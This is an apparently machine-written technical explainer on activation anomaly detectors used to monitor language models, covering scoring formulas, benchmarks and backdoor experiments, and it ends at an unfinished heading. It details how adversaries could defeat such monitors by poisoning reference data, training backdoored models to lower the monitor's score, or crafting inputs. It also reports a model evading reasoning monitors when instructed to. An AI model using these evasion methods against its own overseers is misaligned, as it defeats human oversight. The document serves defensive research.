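# Can activation anomaly detectors for AI monitoring survive contaminated data and adaptive adversaries?

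## What does an activation anomaly detector do, and what could corrupt it?

An activation anomaly detector monitors a neural network by comparing its activations, the numbers it computes internally, on a new input with those on inputs the operator assumes are normal. It raises an alarm when the difference is too large. AI safety researchers study these detectors as a way to catch behaviour that nobody described in advance, such as a hidden instruction planted during training or an attempt to deceive.

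A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, called a vector, from the layer before it and computes a new one, and the last layer produces the output. An activation is the vector computed at one layer for a given input. A language model reads text in small units called tokens and computes a separate activation for every layer and token position. In Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, each activation has 4,096 entries, so a 100-token prompt produces about 13 million numbers.

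Detectors examine activations because a model's output may not reveal a problem. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) point out that a model might conceal objectives that diverge from what its user wants, so monitoring the output alone could fall short. Activation monitoring then depends on a hypothesis they call debated but plausible, that a deceptive model represents its state and goals internally in some detectable form. In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) likewise describe activation monitoring as a way to find harmful behaviour that the surface text does not reveal.

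Monitors can also read the reasoning that some models write before they answer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that monitoring this reasoning has become harder. Astra has more control over its written reasoning than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and less often includes incriminating information in it. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitors, and the company found Astra better aligned overall. It still concluded that auditors need techniques beyond reading the reasoning.

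### From reference inputs to an alarm

To build a detector, an operator first collects a reference set of inputs on which the network presumably behaves normally. The operator runs the network on these inputs, records the activations, and fits a statistical description to them, which may be as simple as the average and spread of each entry in the activation vector. The detector then scores each new input by how far its activation lies from this description, and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold.

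Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, built a monitor that follows this plan with only 200 clean examples. For each example, they took the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and subtracted each layer's vector from the next layer's to track how much the model's internal representation changes between layers. They then computed the mean and standard deviation of every entry of those differences across the 200 examples. For a new prompt, the monitor scores each layer with a simplified Mahalanobis distance (distance from the mean in units of the normal spread), then combines the layer scores into a single number using another distance of the same kind. To set the threshold, the researchers scored each of the 200 examples with a combination rule fitted to the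 other 199, and took the value that 90% of the scores stay below. When a prompt's score exceeds the threshold, the system withholds the model's answer and returns a safe fallback.

This procedure uses no information about any particular attack. The 200 examples determine the centre, the unit of distance and the threshold, so a fault in the examples can affect all three. The examples also have to resemble the inputs the model will receive in use. Min and colleagues found that a general set of instructions did not work for an email assistant or for questions about code.

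Evaluations of these detectors often report two measures. The AUROC is the chance that a random anomalous input scores higher than a random normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The false positive rate is the share of normal inputs that raise an alarm, and unlike the AUROC, it depends on where the operator sets the threshold. Min and colleagues aimed for a false positive rate of 10% and got averages between 12.5% and 15.7% in their main tests, which they attribute to the small number of examples. At 15%, a service that withholds flagged answers would withhold 15,000 of them for every 100,000 normal requests. If ten attacks arrived among those requests, almost all the alarms would be false.

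A detector with a high AUROC can therefore still be unusable as an alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) also cites earlier work to caution that a monitor with an AUROC of 0.998 may not be identifying malicious content at all, and that one with an AUROC of 0.94 can make an AI agent less successful once the monitor's alarms trigger interventions.

### An unusual reason for a familiar output

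The safety case for this kind of monitor owes much to Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), who set out the idea of mechanistic anomaly detection in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (November 2022). ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. Christiano imagines a diamond in a vault, some cameras, and a model that predicts what the cameras will show. In all the training cases, the diamond appears on camera because it is there. In a new case, the model again predicts a picture of the diamond, but this time because a robber has swapped in a fake or tampered with the cameras. The predicted picture is the same, and only the process behind the prediction differs. Christiano proposes finding an explanation of how the model arrives at its prediction in the trusted cases and checking whether it also covers the new one,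 which doesn't require listing the robber's possible tricks in advance.

More abstractly, let *f* be the model together with some property of its output, such as whether the diamond appears safe, and let *D* be a training set on which *f* varies around its average E[*f*]. For a new input *x\**, the task is to work out how much of the deviation *f*(*x\**) − E[*f*] comes from the reasons that explain the variation on *D*, and how much comes from new ones. Christiano's version of anomaly detection looks for inputs that the network processes abnormally, rather than inputs that are unusual in themselves. A network may process an innocuous input abnormally or a bizarre one in the usual way, so this method and ordinary anomaly detection can flag different inputs.

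Christiano's main target was ELK, the problem the vault illustrates. He thought a solution might also help with deceptive alignment, where a model answers accurately during training only to serve some other goal, then answers falsely once deployed. The hope is that different mechanisms produce the true and the false answers, even if both run through the same parts of the network.

There is no generally accepted definition of an "anomalous mechanism", and Erik Jenner and collaborators, in a LessWrong post about empirical work in this area, call finding one arguably the biggest part of the problem. Activation anomaly detectors use the distance between activations as a proxy for the difference between the reasons behind a model's outputs. This proxy can fail because a new reason may leave the activations close to their usual values, while something new but harmless may move them a long way.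 Harmless novelty would remain a problem even with a perfect account of reasons. As Christiano notes, if the training cases contain no robbery attempts, a clever defence that really does keep the diamond safe may look just as abnormal as tampering.

Most experiments test detectors on backdoors. A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a rare phrase. Whoever plants it knows exactly which inputs are anomalous and can check the detector's answers. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, explain that researchers rely on backdoors because they cannot reliably obtain models that deceive of their own accord. Backdoors are an imperfect substitute because, as Jenner and collaborators observe, an attacker explicitly trains a backdoored model to misbehave, whereas the worry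 is that a scheming model would misbehave without such training.

Christiano's version of the task is to recognise a backdoor trigger when it arrives, which he expected to be far easier than inspecting a model beforehand to decide whether it has a backdoor. He also described a harder version, in which the defender must commit to a detection method before the attacker chooses how to insert the backdoor. That attacker is an adaptive adversary, who can design the attack to evade the detector.

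### Working without examples of the bad behaviour

The main alternative is a supervised probe, a small classifier that a developer trains on labelled examples of both good and bad behaviour. The probe is often just a weighted sum of the activation's entries. Labels help when they are available. On Llama-3-8B, Min and colleagues trained classifiers on their monitor's layer scores, using triggered examples from some attacks and testing on others. The best classifier missed 5.6% of triggered inputs on average, while the monitor without labels missed 9.4%.

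A probe may not need many labels. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes to recognise spam and dishonest answers using one to ten positive examples. Adding hundreds or more ordinary examples, instead of balancing the two classes, raised the AUROC of the best probes by about 0.05. They acknowledge that spam is an easy concept for a modern language model, so the result may not extend to subtler misconduct. Still, once an operator has confirmed a few incidents of one kind, a probe for that kind becomes a serious alternative to an anomaly detector. The case for anomaly detection is strongest for kinds of incident that have no labelled examples yet.

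*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) argues that a detector that scores only how typical an input is can in principle flag attacks nobody has catalogued. The paper also warns that such a detector can flag legitimate inputs that differ from the reference set, and that an operator tired of false alarms may loosen the threshold, letting more unsafe inputs through. It recommends using these detectors to complement supervised ones.

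A detector's performance also depends on how much data it has when it judges an input. In online detection, it judges each input alone as it arrives, using only the reference set. In offline detection, it also has a whole batch of new, unlabelled inputs. EleutherAI, a research group that has tested both, suggests that offline detection is easier when the anomalies share a few mechanisms, because the batch then contains many examples of each. This advantage may disappear if every anomaly is of a new kind. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, found offline detectors modestly better. They compare the online setting to high-stakes use, where the operator needs to catch bad behaviour the first time it happens.

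Some offline methods don't need a trusted set. Johnston and colleagues mention SPECTRE, a backdoor defence that assumes only that anomalous examples are rare in the data. Such a method has to estimate what is normal from data that already contains the anomalies.

### Three threats and an accident

An adversary can interfere at different points in this process, and because the effects differ, a remedy for one may not help with another.

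| Threat | What the adversary controls | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Contaminated reference data | Some of the examples to which the operator fits the detector | The reference set contains only normal behaviour |
| A model trained so that its anomalies look normal | The model's training or its weights | Abnormal behaviour produces abnormal activations |
| Inputs crafted against the detector | The inputs, with whatever knowledge of the detector the adversary has or can gain by probing it | Harmful inputs score high even when an adversary searches for ones that do not |

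Contamination can enter wherever the operator gathers reference inputs from sources that others can write to, such as user traffic or public datasets. Bad examples may then shift the average or inflate the spread, which lets other bad examples pass or makes normal inputs raise alarms. More elaborate detectors also depend on clean reference data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trains a second model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on texts that contain no triggers. The gap between the two models should then be near zero on ordinary prompts and large where the hidden behaviour operates. If triggered texts got into the training set, the second model could learn the hidden behaviour too, and the gap would shrink.

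A reshaped model is a different problem, because the reference set can be clean. To simulate such an attack, Min and colleagues added their own monitor's score to the training loss on triggered inputs. This trains the model to keep the backdoor while lowering the score that would expose it.

An adversary can attack by crafting inputs, without altering the data or the model. Keenan and colleagues consider all activation-based methods vulnerable to this, because an attacker can look for inputs that produce harmful behaviour while mimicking normal activation patterns. Min and colleagues tested their monitor against adaptive backdoor training but left adaptive inputs to future work.

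*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US standards agency NIST, gives a general taxonomy of such attacks. A presentation by Vassilev lists the attacker's possible capabilities as control over the training set, the model or the source code, and query access. For an anomaly detector, "the training set" could mean the model's training data, where poison can plant a backdoor, or the detector's reference set, where poison can hide one. If the operator draws the reference set from the model's own training data, a single adversary can do both.

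The reference data can also be wrong even if no one has tampered with it. In two of the 56 combinations of model, task and attack that Min and colleagues tested, the backdoored model produced backdoor-like outputs on clean inputs too. The monitor's baseline for normal behaviour therefore already included the misbehaviour, and about 77% of triggered inputs got through. The researchers left both cases out of their headline averages because the method assumes a backdoor that stays dormant on clean inputs. Including the failed case raises the average share of attacks that got through on Llama-3-8B from 4.2% to 9.4%. The exclusion is reasonable for measuring the method under its own assumption, but an operator may have no way to check that assumption, especially if the misbehaviour is subtle.

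Christiano allowed for something similar in an appendix. Tampering may have some small probability in the training set however carefully an operator prepares it, so he assumes only that bad reasons account for less than a fraction ε of the cases. His procedure considers every collection of reasons that explains at least 1 − ε of the normal pattern, and flags a new case if any such collection fails to explain it. This makes a legitimate reason rarer than ε indistinguishable from tampering, so an operator who raises ε to tolerate more contamination will also have to distrust more rare but innocent cases.

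Robust statistics starts from much the same premise. It studies how to estimate quantities such as an average or a spread when a fraction ε of the data may be wrong, so it directly addresses contaminated reference data. This may include accidental contamination, provided the misbehaving examples remain a minority. It is less clear how much robust statistics helps against a reshaped model or a crafted input, because the estimates of normal activations may already be correct in those cases. More accurate estimates might still leave an attacker less room to hide, but we don't know how much less.

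## How do the main detectors turn an activation into a score?

Most activation anomaly detectors build on the Mahalanobis distance, the distance from the reference mean in units of the normal spread in each direction. The operator estimates two quantities from the reference set. One is the mean vector *μ*. The other is the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each entry of the activation varies and how the entries vary together. For a new activation *x*, the squared distance is

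*d*²(*x*) = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)

Suppose an activation has two entries, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a correlation of 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together on normal inputs. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both about 2.8 from the mean in ordinary distance. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are 4.4 and 40. The distance is much larger for (2, −2) because one entry is rarely high while the other is low on normal inputs.

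The gap comes from dividing by different variances. Normal activations have variance 1.8 along the line where the two entries are equal and only 0.2 along the line where they are opposite. Both points have a squared ordinary distance of 8, so their squared Mahalanobis distances are 8/1.8, or about 4.4, and 8/0.2, or 40. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) writes the general case as a sum of *l*²/*λ* over the principal directions of the covariance, where *l* is the activation's displacement along a direction and *λ* is the normal variance along it. Rescaling the data so that every direction has variance 1 is called whitening, and the Mahalanobis distance is ordinary length after whitening.

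### The chi-squared cutoff

If normal activations follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to many dimensions, then each term in that sum is the square of a standard normal variable. The sum then follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are dimensions, so an operator can look up the cutoff for any false positive rate. In two dimensions, the cutoff for a 1% false positive rate is 9.2. About 11% of normal inputs would score higher than the point (2, 2), and about two in a billion would score higher than (2, −2). *OOD* in the title above stands for "out of distribution", meaning unlike the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) points out that the distance is equivalent to the negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian, up to a constant and a scale factor.

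The same calculation shows how a detector can miss a real anomaly when the activation has many dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, normal inputs have an average squared distance of 4,096 with a standard deviation of about 90, and the 1% cutoff is near 4,310. An anomaly that is ten standard deviations from the mean in one direction and ordinary in all the others would score only about 100 above that average, so it would usually fall below the cutoff.

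Real activations also depart from the Gaussian assumption. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) ran a standard normality test on an image classifier's activations, and every class failed. When activations have heavier tails than a Gaussian, a chi-squared cutoff flags more normal inputs than the operator intended.

Many operators therefore set the cutoff from the scores of clean examples. Hu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DUP*, a backdoor defence for language models, hold back some clean examples and choose the threshold that flags 5% of them. Examples used to fit the mean and covariance would score too low against them, which is also why Min and colleagues score each example against the others. Clean inputs can still be flagged if they are harder than the reference examples. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent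 Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fitted a detector to easy questions that the model answered truthfully, and warn that it is hard to choose a threshold that also accepts truthful answers to hard questions.

### Which layer and which token?

A network produces many activations for each input, and the operator has to choose which to score. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), which introduced Mahalanobis scoring for neural network classifiers, computes the distance to the nearest class mean at every layer and combines these distances using weights from a logistic regression. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) objects that fitting these weights requires example anomalies, which the operator may not have, and uses a single late layer instead.

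Using only clean text, Hu and colleagues pick the three layers that best separate its classes, then take the mean or maximum of the distances from those layers. This suits a sentiment or topic classifier, but an open-ended assistant has no obvious classes to separate. Keenan and colleagues spread the Mahalanobis detectors in their comparison over eight of the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and combined the scores.

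Min and colleagues use every layer because they found preliminary evidence that jailbreaks show up in early layers, prompt injections in middle layers and backdoors in later ones. They combine the layer scores with a second Mahalanobis distance, so an unusual pattern across layers can raise an alarm even if no single layer stands out. However, many uninformative layers can dilute the signal from a good one. For one backdoor in a 14-billion-parameter model, the combined score missed 10% of the attacks, even though the best single layer had an AUROC of 0.989.

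Mallen and colleagues reduce each layer's activations from thousands of entries to one, the output of a linear probe trained to judge whether an answer is correct. They then combine the probe outputs into one vector and compute its Mahalanobis distance. This method misses any anomaly that doesn't affect the probe outputs.

Detectors commonly use the activation at the last token of the prompt, but averaging over tokens uses more of the text. Chen, Bi and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, averaged over all tokens and all intermediate layers, which gave better detection than a single summary token from the last layer. Averaging can also erase an anomaly. *AP-OOD* (2026) illustrates this with normal and anomalous sequences that have indistinguishable means. For instance, if one entry of the activation alternates between +1 and −1 on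 normal text and stays at 0 on anomalous text, its average is 0 in both cases.

### Estimating a covariance from too few examples

The covariance matrix of a 4,096-entry activation contains about 8.4 million distinct numbers. A reference set of 200 examples can vary in at most 199 directions around its mean, so the estimated variance in the other 3,897 is exactly zero. The matrix then has no inverse, so the distance can't be computed with the usual formula, which requires one.

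Shrinkage repairs this by blending the sample covariance *S* with a simpler matrix. In a common form,

Σ = (1 − *ρ*)*S* + *ρv*I

where *v* is the average variance over all directions, I is the identity matrix and *ρ* lies between 0 and 1. Keenan and colleagues set the shrinkage to 0.05. Under this formula, a direction in which the reference set never varied receives 5% of the average variance. A displacement in that direction then adds 20 times as much to the squared distance as an equal displacement in a direction of average variance. The choice of *ρ* therefore determines how strongly the detector responds to directions about which the reference set contains no information. The Ledoit–Wolf method estimates *ρ* from the data, and Min and colleagues use it for the covariance of their layer scores, where they have 200 examples and between 28 and 48 dimensions.

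Operators can also drop the directions they cannot estimate. For one of their scores, Johnston and colleagues project the data onto the directions in which the reference set varies, so that score cannot detect an anomaly confined to the remaining directions.

A diagonal covariance is even simpler. It keeps the variance of each entry and sets every correlation to zero, so the operator needs to estimate only 4,096 variances. Min and colleagues use it within each layer, arguing that misbehaviour produces its clearest shifts in entries that barely vary on clean inputs. But without the correlation, (2, 2) and (2, −2) in the two-dimensional example both get a squared distance of 8, so the score no longer separates them.

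### Subtracting what normal inputs share

Ren and colleagues studied why the Mahalanobis distance struggles with anomalies that resemble normal data. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs, and treated a similar collection, CIFAR-10, as anomalous. The anomalies were clearly further from the mean than the normal images in the 120 directions of greatest variance. The two groups looked alike in the remaining directions, which contributed so much to the total distance that they obscured the difference.

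Their remedy, the relative Mahalanobis distance, compares two fits:

*RMD*ₖ(*x*) = *d*²ₖ(*x*) − *d*²₀(*x*)

Here *d*²ₖ is the squared distance to the mean of class *k*, using a covariance that all the classes share, and *d*²₀ is the squared distance under a single Gaussian fitted to all the data regardless of class. The score is the smallest difference across the classes. Directions that do not distinguish the classes contribute almost equally to both distances and cancel, which raised the AUROC in this experiment from 0.75 to 0.81. The advantage shrank or disappeared on several benchmarks with a pretrained network fine-tuned on the normal data.

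The method needs a background fit that differs from the main fit. If the whole reference set forms one class, the two Gaussians are identical and the difference between the distances is always zero. This is a problem for language models, which usually have no classes. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) proposes a simplified relative distance. Mallen and colleagues describe it as subtracting the diagonal from the covariance matrix. It separated harmful requests from ordinary ones better than the standard distance at every layer and model size tested. Johnston and colleagues dropped a version of it after it did poorly on their own models.

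### What Mahalanobis++ changes

*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) traces many failures of the Mahalanobis distance to the length of the activation vectors. If activations were Gaussian, their lengths would cluster tightly around √(tr Σ + ‖*μ*‖²), where tr Σ is the total variance. In several image classifiers, the lengths instead varied widely within and between classes. In one of them, short activations got low anomaly scores and long ones got high scores, whether or not the image was normal. This helps explain why Mahalanobis detectors can miss something as odd as a plain black image, which tends to produce a short activation.

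Their fix is to divide every activation by its length before estimating the means and covariance, and to do the same to each new activation:

*x* → *x* / ‖*x*‖

After activations are rescaled to the same length, only their direction affects the score. In most of the models, the rescaled activations were closer to a Gaussian with a shared covariance. With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, the average share of anomalies missed fell from 42.5% to 34.9% across 44 models. Detection did not improve in three of the models, including two whose activation lengths were already well behaved.

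Normalising activations to length 1 makes an anomaly that changes only an activation's length undetectable, but it also limits how far one bad reference example can move the mean. Replacing one of 200 normalised vectors moves the mean by at most 0.01, whereas without normalisation, a long enough vector could move it any distance.

### Neighbours instead of a mean

A nearest-neighbour detector stores the reference activations and makes no assumption about the shape of their distribution. Sun and colleagues normalise the activations to length 1 and score a new one by its distance to the *k*-th nearest reference activation. They choose the threshold so that a high share of normal data, such as 95%, passes. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) sets the threshold using the reference activations' distances to their own *k*-th nearest neighbours. Neither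 version requires inverting a covariance matrix, a step that can be numerically unstable.

The local outlier factor (LOF) adjusts for the fact that some regions are naturally sparser than others. For a reference point *o*, let *r*ₖ(*o*) be the distance to its own *k*-th neighbour. The "reachability distance" from *x* to *o* is either *r*ₖ(*o*) or the actual distance between them, whichever is larger. The local density at *x* is 1 divided by the average reachability distance to its *k* nearest neighbours, and

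LOF(*x*) = average local density of the *k* neighbours / local density at *x*

A local outlier factor (LOF) near 1 means *x* lies in a region about as crowded as its neighbours' regions, and a larger value means *x* is more isolated than its neighbours. If *x* is 3 units from neighbours that are themselves 1 unit apart, its LOF is about 3. If those neighbours are 5 units apart, its LOF is about 1. A plain nearest-neighbour score would be 3 in both cases. Johnston and colleagues apply LOF separately to the activations at each layer.

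### Learned densities and features

A Gaussian mixture describes normal activations as several overlapping clusters, each with its own weight, mean and covariance, and scores an activation by how improbable it is under the mixture. This can represent a reference set with different kinds of data, such as code and conversation, but each extra cluster adds another covariance to estimate. Johnston and colleagues use a two-cluster version offline. They fit one Gaussian to the trusted data and one to the new data, then repeatedly reassign the new examples between the clusters and refit.

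A normalising flow is a neural network that transforms activations, reversibly, into a variable *z* = *g*(*x*) with a simple known distribution. The probability density of the original activation follows from

log *p*(*x*) = log *p*(*z*) + log |det ∂*g*/∂*x*|

where the last term accounts for how much the transformation stretches or squeezes space around *x*. A low density gives a high anomaly score. Johnston and colleagues trained their flow on the base model, before the fine-tuning that introduced the unusual behaviour. They tried both the density itself and a Mahalanobis distance computed on the flow's output. The extra flexibility of a flow does not guarantee better detection. When Ren and colleagues replaced the Gaussians in their relative score with flows, the AUROC was 0.78, slightly below the 0.81 they got with Gaussians.

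A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses each activation into a small set of numbers, adds random noise to them, and reconstructs the activation from the result. Training on normal activations should make it better at reconstructing those than others, so the score is the reconstruction error, ‖*x* − *x̂*‖². The VAE that Keenan and colleagues tested compresses activations to 32 numbers.

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a combination of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary. Some of these features correspond to recognisable concepts. Johnston and colleagues run the reference set through a sparse autoencoder and list every feature that becomes active. A new input's score is the number of its active features that are not on the list. They also try a diagonal Mahalanobis distance on the feature values, which also accounts for how strongly each feature is active.

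### The quantum entropy score

The quantum entropy (QUE) score is designed to detect anomalies that look ordinary individually. Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019), in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*, observe that an outlier can have a typical length and typical distances to its neighbours. A group of such outliers can still shift the mean, and when it does, it adds variance in the direction of the shift. QUE measures this extra variance, so it needs a batch of examples to score together.

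The version in Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, first whitens the batch using an estimate of the clean mean and covariance. For a whitened activation *h*, the score is

*τ*(*h*) = *h*ᵀ*Qh* / tr(*Q*), with *Q* = exp( *α*(*C* − I) / (‖*C*‖ − 1) )

where *C* is the covariance of the whitened batch and ‖*C*‖ is its largest variance in any direction. The matrix exponential keeps the principal directions of *C* and turns the variance *c* along each one into a weight proportional to exp(*α*(*c* − 1)/(‖*C*‖ − 1)). QUE is then a weighted average of the squared displacements along those directions.

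The parameter *α* sets how unequal the weights are. At *α* = 0, *Q* is the identity matrix and every direction counts equally, so the score in *D* dimensions is ‖*h*‖²/*D*, which is proportional to the squared length after whitening. As *α* grows, the weight concentrates on the top principal direction *v*, and the score approaches the squared projection (*v*ᵀ*h*)².

A whitened batch with 50 dimensions illustrates what happens in between. One direction has variance 3, one has variance 2, and the other 48 have variance 1, as they would in clean data.

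| *α* | Weight on the direction with variance 3 | Weight on the direction with variance 2 | Weight on each other direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 4 | 50% | 7% | 0.9% |
| ∞ | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At *α* = 4, the value that Hayase and colleagues use in all their experiments, the score still gives some weight to a second group of anomalies pointing in a different direction. A projection on the top direction would miss that group, and plain length would make both groups hard to detect by including 48 uninformative directions. Because the score divides by ‖*C*‖ − 1, the top direction gets the largest weight even when its extra variance is tiny, as it might be in a clean batch. The scores rank examples within a batch, but a high rank alone does not show that the batch contains anomalies.

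Hayase and colleagues have no trusted set, so they estimate the clean mean and covariance by applying robust estimators to the contaminated data. Johnston and colleagues have a trusted set and use its covariance to whiten the batch. If that set contained the same anomalies in the same proportion as the batch, whitening would return the inflated direction to variance 1, and QUE could not detect the anomalies.

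### Which estimates can an adversary corrupt?

With clean reference data, the different formulas may give similar results. Johnston and colleagues compared detectors across datasets and layers and found that the Mahalanobis distance's results had a correlation of 0.97 with those of LOF and 0.99 with those of the count of unseen features. Contamination could make the results diverge, because the scores depend on different estimates.

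| Score | What the operator takes from the reference set | How planted examples can hide a similar anomaly |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Mean and covariance | Pull the mean towards it or inflate the variance in its direction |
| Diagonal Mahalanobis | Mean and variance of each entry | The same, one entry at a time |
| Relative Mahalanobis | Class means, shared covariance, background mean and covariance | Lower the class distance or raise the background distance |
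| Mahalanobis++ | Mean and covariance of length-1 activations | Shift or widen the range of normal directions |
| Nearest neighbours | The stored activations | Supply *k* close neighbours |
| Local outlier factor | The stored activations and their local densities | Form a cluster around it |
| Gaussian mixture | Weight, mean and covariance of each cluster | Take over a cluster |
| Normalising flow | The flow's weights, if the operator trains it on the reference set | Raise the density near it |
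| Variational autoencoder | The network's weights | Train the network to rebuild it |
| Unseen sparse features | The list of features already seen | Activate its telltale features once |
| QUE | The mean and covariance for whitening | Shrink its direction before scoring |

The count of unseen features is especially fragile because a single example planted in the reference set can permanently mark a feature as seen. How fragile the other scores are depends largely on whether they are global, using the mean and covariance of the whole set, or local, using individual neighbours.

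Suppose 1,000 reference activations have mean 0 and variance 1 along some direction, and a future anomaly will lie at 10, for a squared distance of 100. An adversary replaces five of the reference examples with ones almost identical to the anomaly. The mean moves to 0.05 and the variance rises to about 1.5, so the anomaly's squared Mahalanobis distance falls to about 66, which is still far beyond any reasonable cutoff for one direction. A nearest-neighbour detector with *k* = 5 misses the anomaly, because the anomaly's fifth-nearest neighbour is now a planted example and its score is close to zero. With a larger *k*, the adversary must plant more examples, though they may still be a small share of the data. Sun and colleagues used *k* = 50 with 50,000 reference images, where 50 planted examples would be 0.1% of the data.

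Now suppose the adversary plants one example at 1,000. The variance rises to about 1,000 and the anomaly's squared Mahalanobis distance drops below 0.1, while its nearest-neighbour score hardly changes because the planted example is far from the anomaly. One extreme example can make an unprotected global score useless along a whole direction, but an example that extreme is also easy to spot. To lower the anomaly's local score, an adversary has to place examples close to where the anomaly will fall. This may be easy for someone who has planted a backdoor, since other inputs with the same trigger are likely to produce similar activations.

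## How well do they work with clean reference data and no adversary?

With clean reference data and nobody trying to evade them, activation anomaly detectors range from nearly perfect to no better than guessing. Results depend heavily on the kind of anomaly, the model, and whether normal inputs during use resemble the reference set. Researchers planted the misbehaviour in many of the experiments below, but they did not contaminate the reference set or design the model or its inputs to fool the detector.

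### Alice, Bob and harder questions

Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to answer questions correctly when the prompt contains a name from an "Alice-like" group, and to follow a faulty rule that is only sometimes right when it contains a "Bob-like" name. The questions cover arithmetic, city populations, the hemisphere a city lies in, science (the SciQ dataset), the sentiment of a text, and whether one statement follows from another (natural language inference, or NLI). The detector is given only Alice-like examples in advance, and must detect from the activations when the model has switched to Bob's rule.

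Mallen and colleagues, who designed the original version, used only the names Alice and Bob. EleutherAI gives the average AUROC for that version as 0.95, but points out that a detector could get a perfect score by noticing which name was in the prompt. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names. Their reference set pairs four Alice-like names with the easiest quarter of the questions. The test uses the hardest quarter, with 12 new Alice-like names and 12 Bob-like ones, so even the normal test inputs differ from the reference set. On Mistral, the extra names made detection worse or no better on every task except modular addition.

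The Mahalanobis distance had an average online AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama. The Llama average combines two very different sets of results.

| Task | AUROC on Llama | Did Llama learn to answer differently for Bob? |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, subtraction, multiplication, squaring | 1.000 on each | Yes |
| Modular addition | 0.964 | Yes |
| Sentiment | 0.541 | Yes |
| NLI | 0.532 | No |
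| Hemisphere | 0.517 | No |
| Population | 0.491 | Yes |
| SciQ | 0.365 | No |

The five arithmetic tasks average 0.99 and the other five average 0.49. In three of those other five, Llama had not learned to behave differently for Bob-like names, so there was little or nothing to detect. Leaving out those three tasks raises the overall average to 0.86. The detector's real failures were on sentiment and population, where it performed at about chance even though Llama did change its behaviour. Mistral, trained with the same recipe, was much easier to monitor on the population questions, where the local outlier factor reached 0.987, compared with 0.581 on Llama.

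SciQ scored below 0.5, which means normal inputs tended to look more anomalous than Bob's. The likely reason is that the correct answer happened to be "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. An honest answer to a hard question therefore differed from almost everything in the reference set.

Some results bear on Christiano's original hope of detecting when a model gives a familiar output for an unusual reason. On questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.828 on Mistral and 0.750 on Llama, slightly better than on questions where they disagree, so the detector was not just picking up wrong answers. However, the names differ even when the answers agree, so it may have detected the kind of name rather than the rule the model was applying.

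The quantum entropy score, which uses the whole test batch, did better, averaging 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. Bob has only one faulty rule per task, which favours offline methods.

### What makes an anomaly detectable?

Johnston and colleagues traced most of this variation to how far apart the two kinds of activation lie. If *a* and *b* are the average activations for Alice-like and Bob-like prompts at some layer, and Σ is the covariance of all of them together, the separation is

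*S* = ‖*a* − *b*‖² / tr Σ

or the squared distance between the averages as a share of the total variance. No detector performed well where *S* was below 0.01, and few performed badly where it was above 0.1. SciQ, with its reversed labels, was the notable exception.

A rough calculation shows why detection could improve so sharply between those values. Suppose normal activations vary equally in all 4,096 directions, and anomalies have the same spread around a shifted mean. An *S* of 0.01 is then a shift of 6.4 standard deviations. This adds only about 41 to the squared Mahalanobis distance, which has a standard deviation of about 90 across normal activations, so the AUROC is roughly 0.62. An *S* of 0.1 adds about 410 and gives an AUROC above 0.99. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so these numbers are only illustrative.

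In a follow-up on Llama, EleutherAI found that bigger changes in behaviour were only weakly associated with bigger separation in activations. Llama was less confident than Mistral when following Bob's rules and leaned more towards the correct answer, which may explain part of the difference between the models. But the separation between the models' outputs accounted for only 9% of the variation in the separation between their activations. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods would not reliably detect.

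But an operator can't calculate *S* without examples of the anomaly. EleutherAI tried using the variance of the model's outputs instead, which requires no such examples, but it explained only 21% of the variation in separation.

### Do more detectors help?

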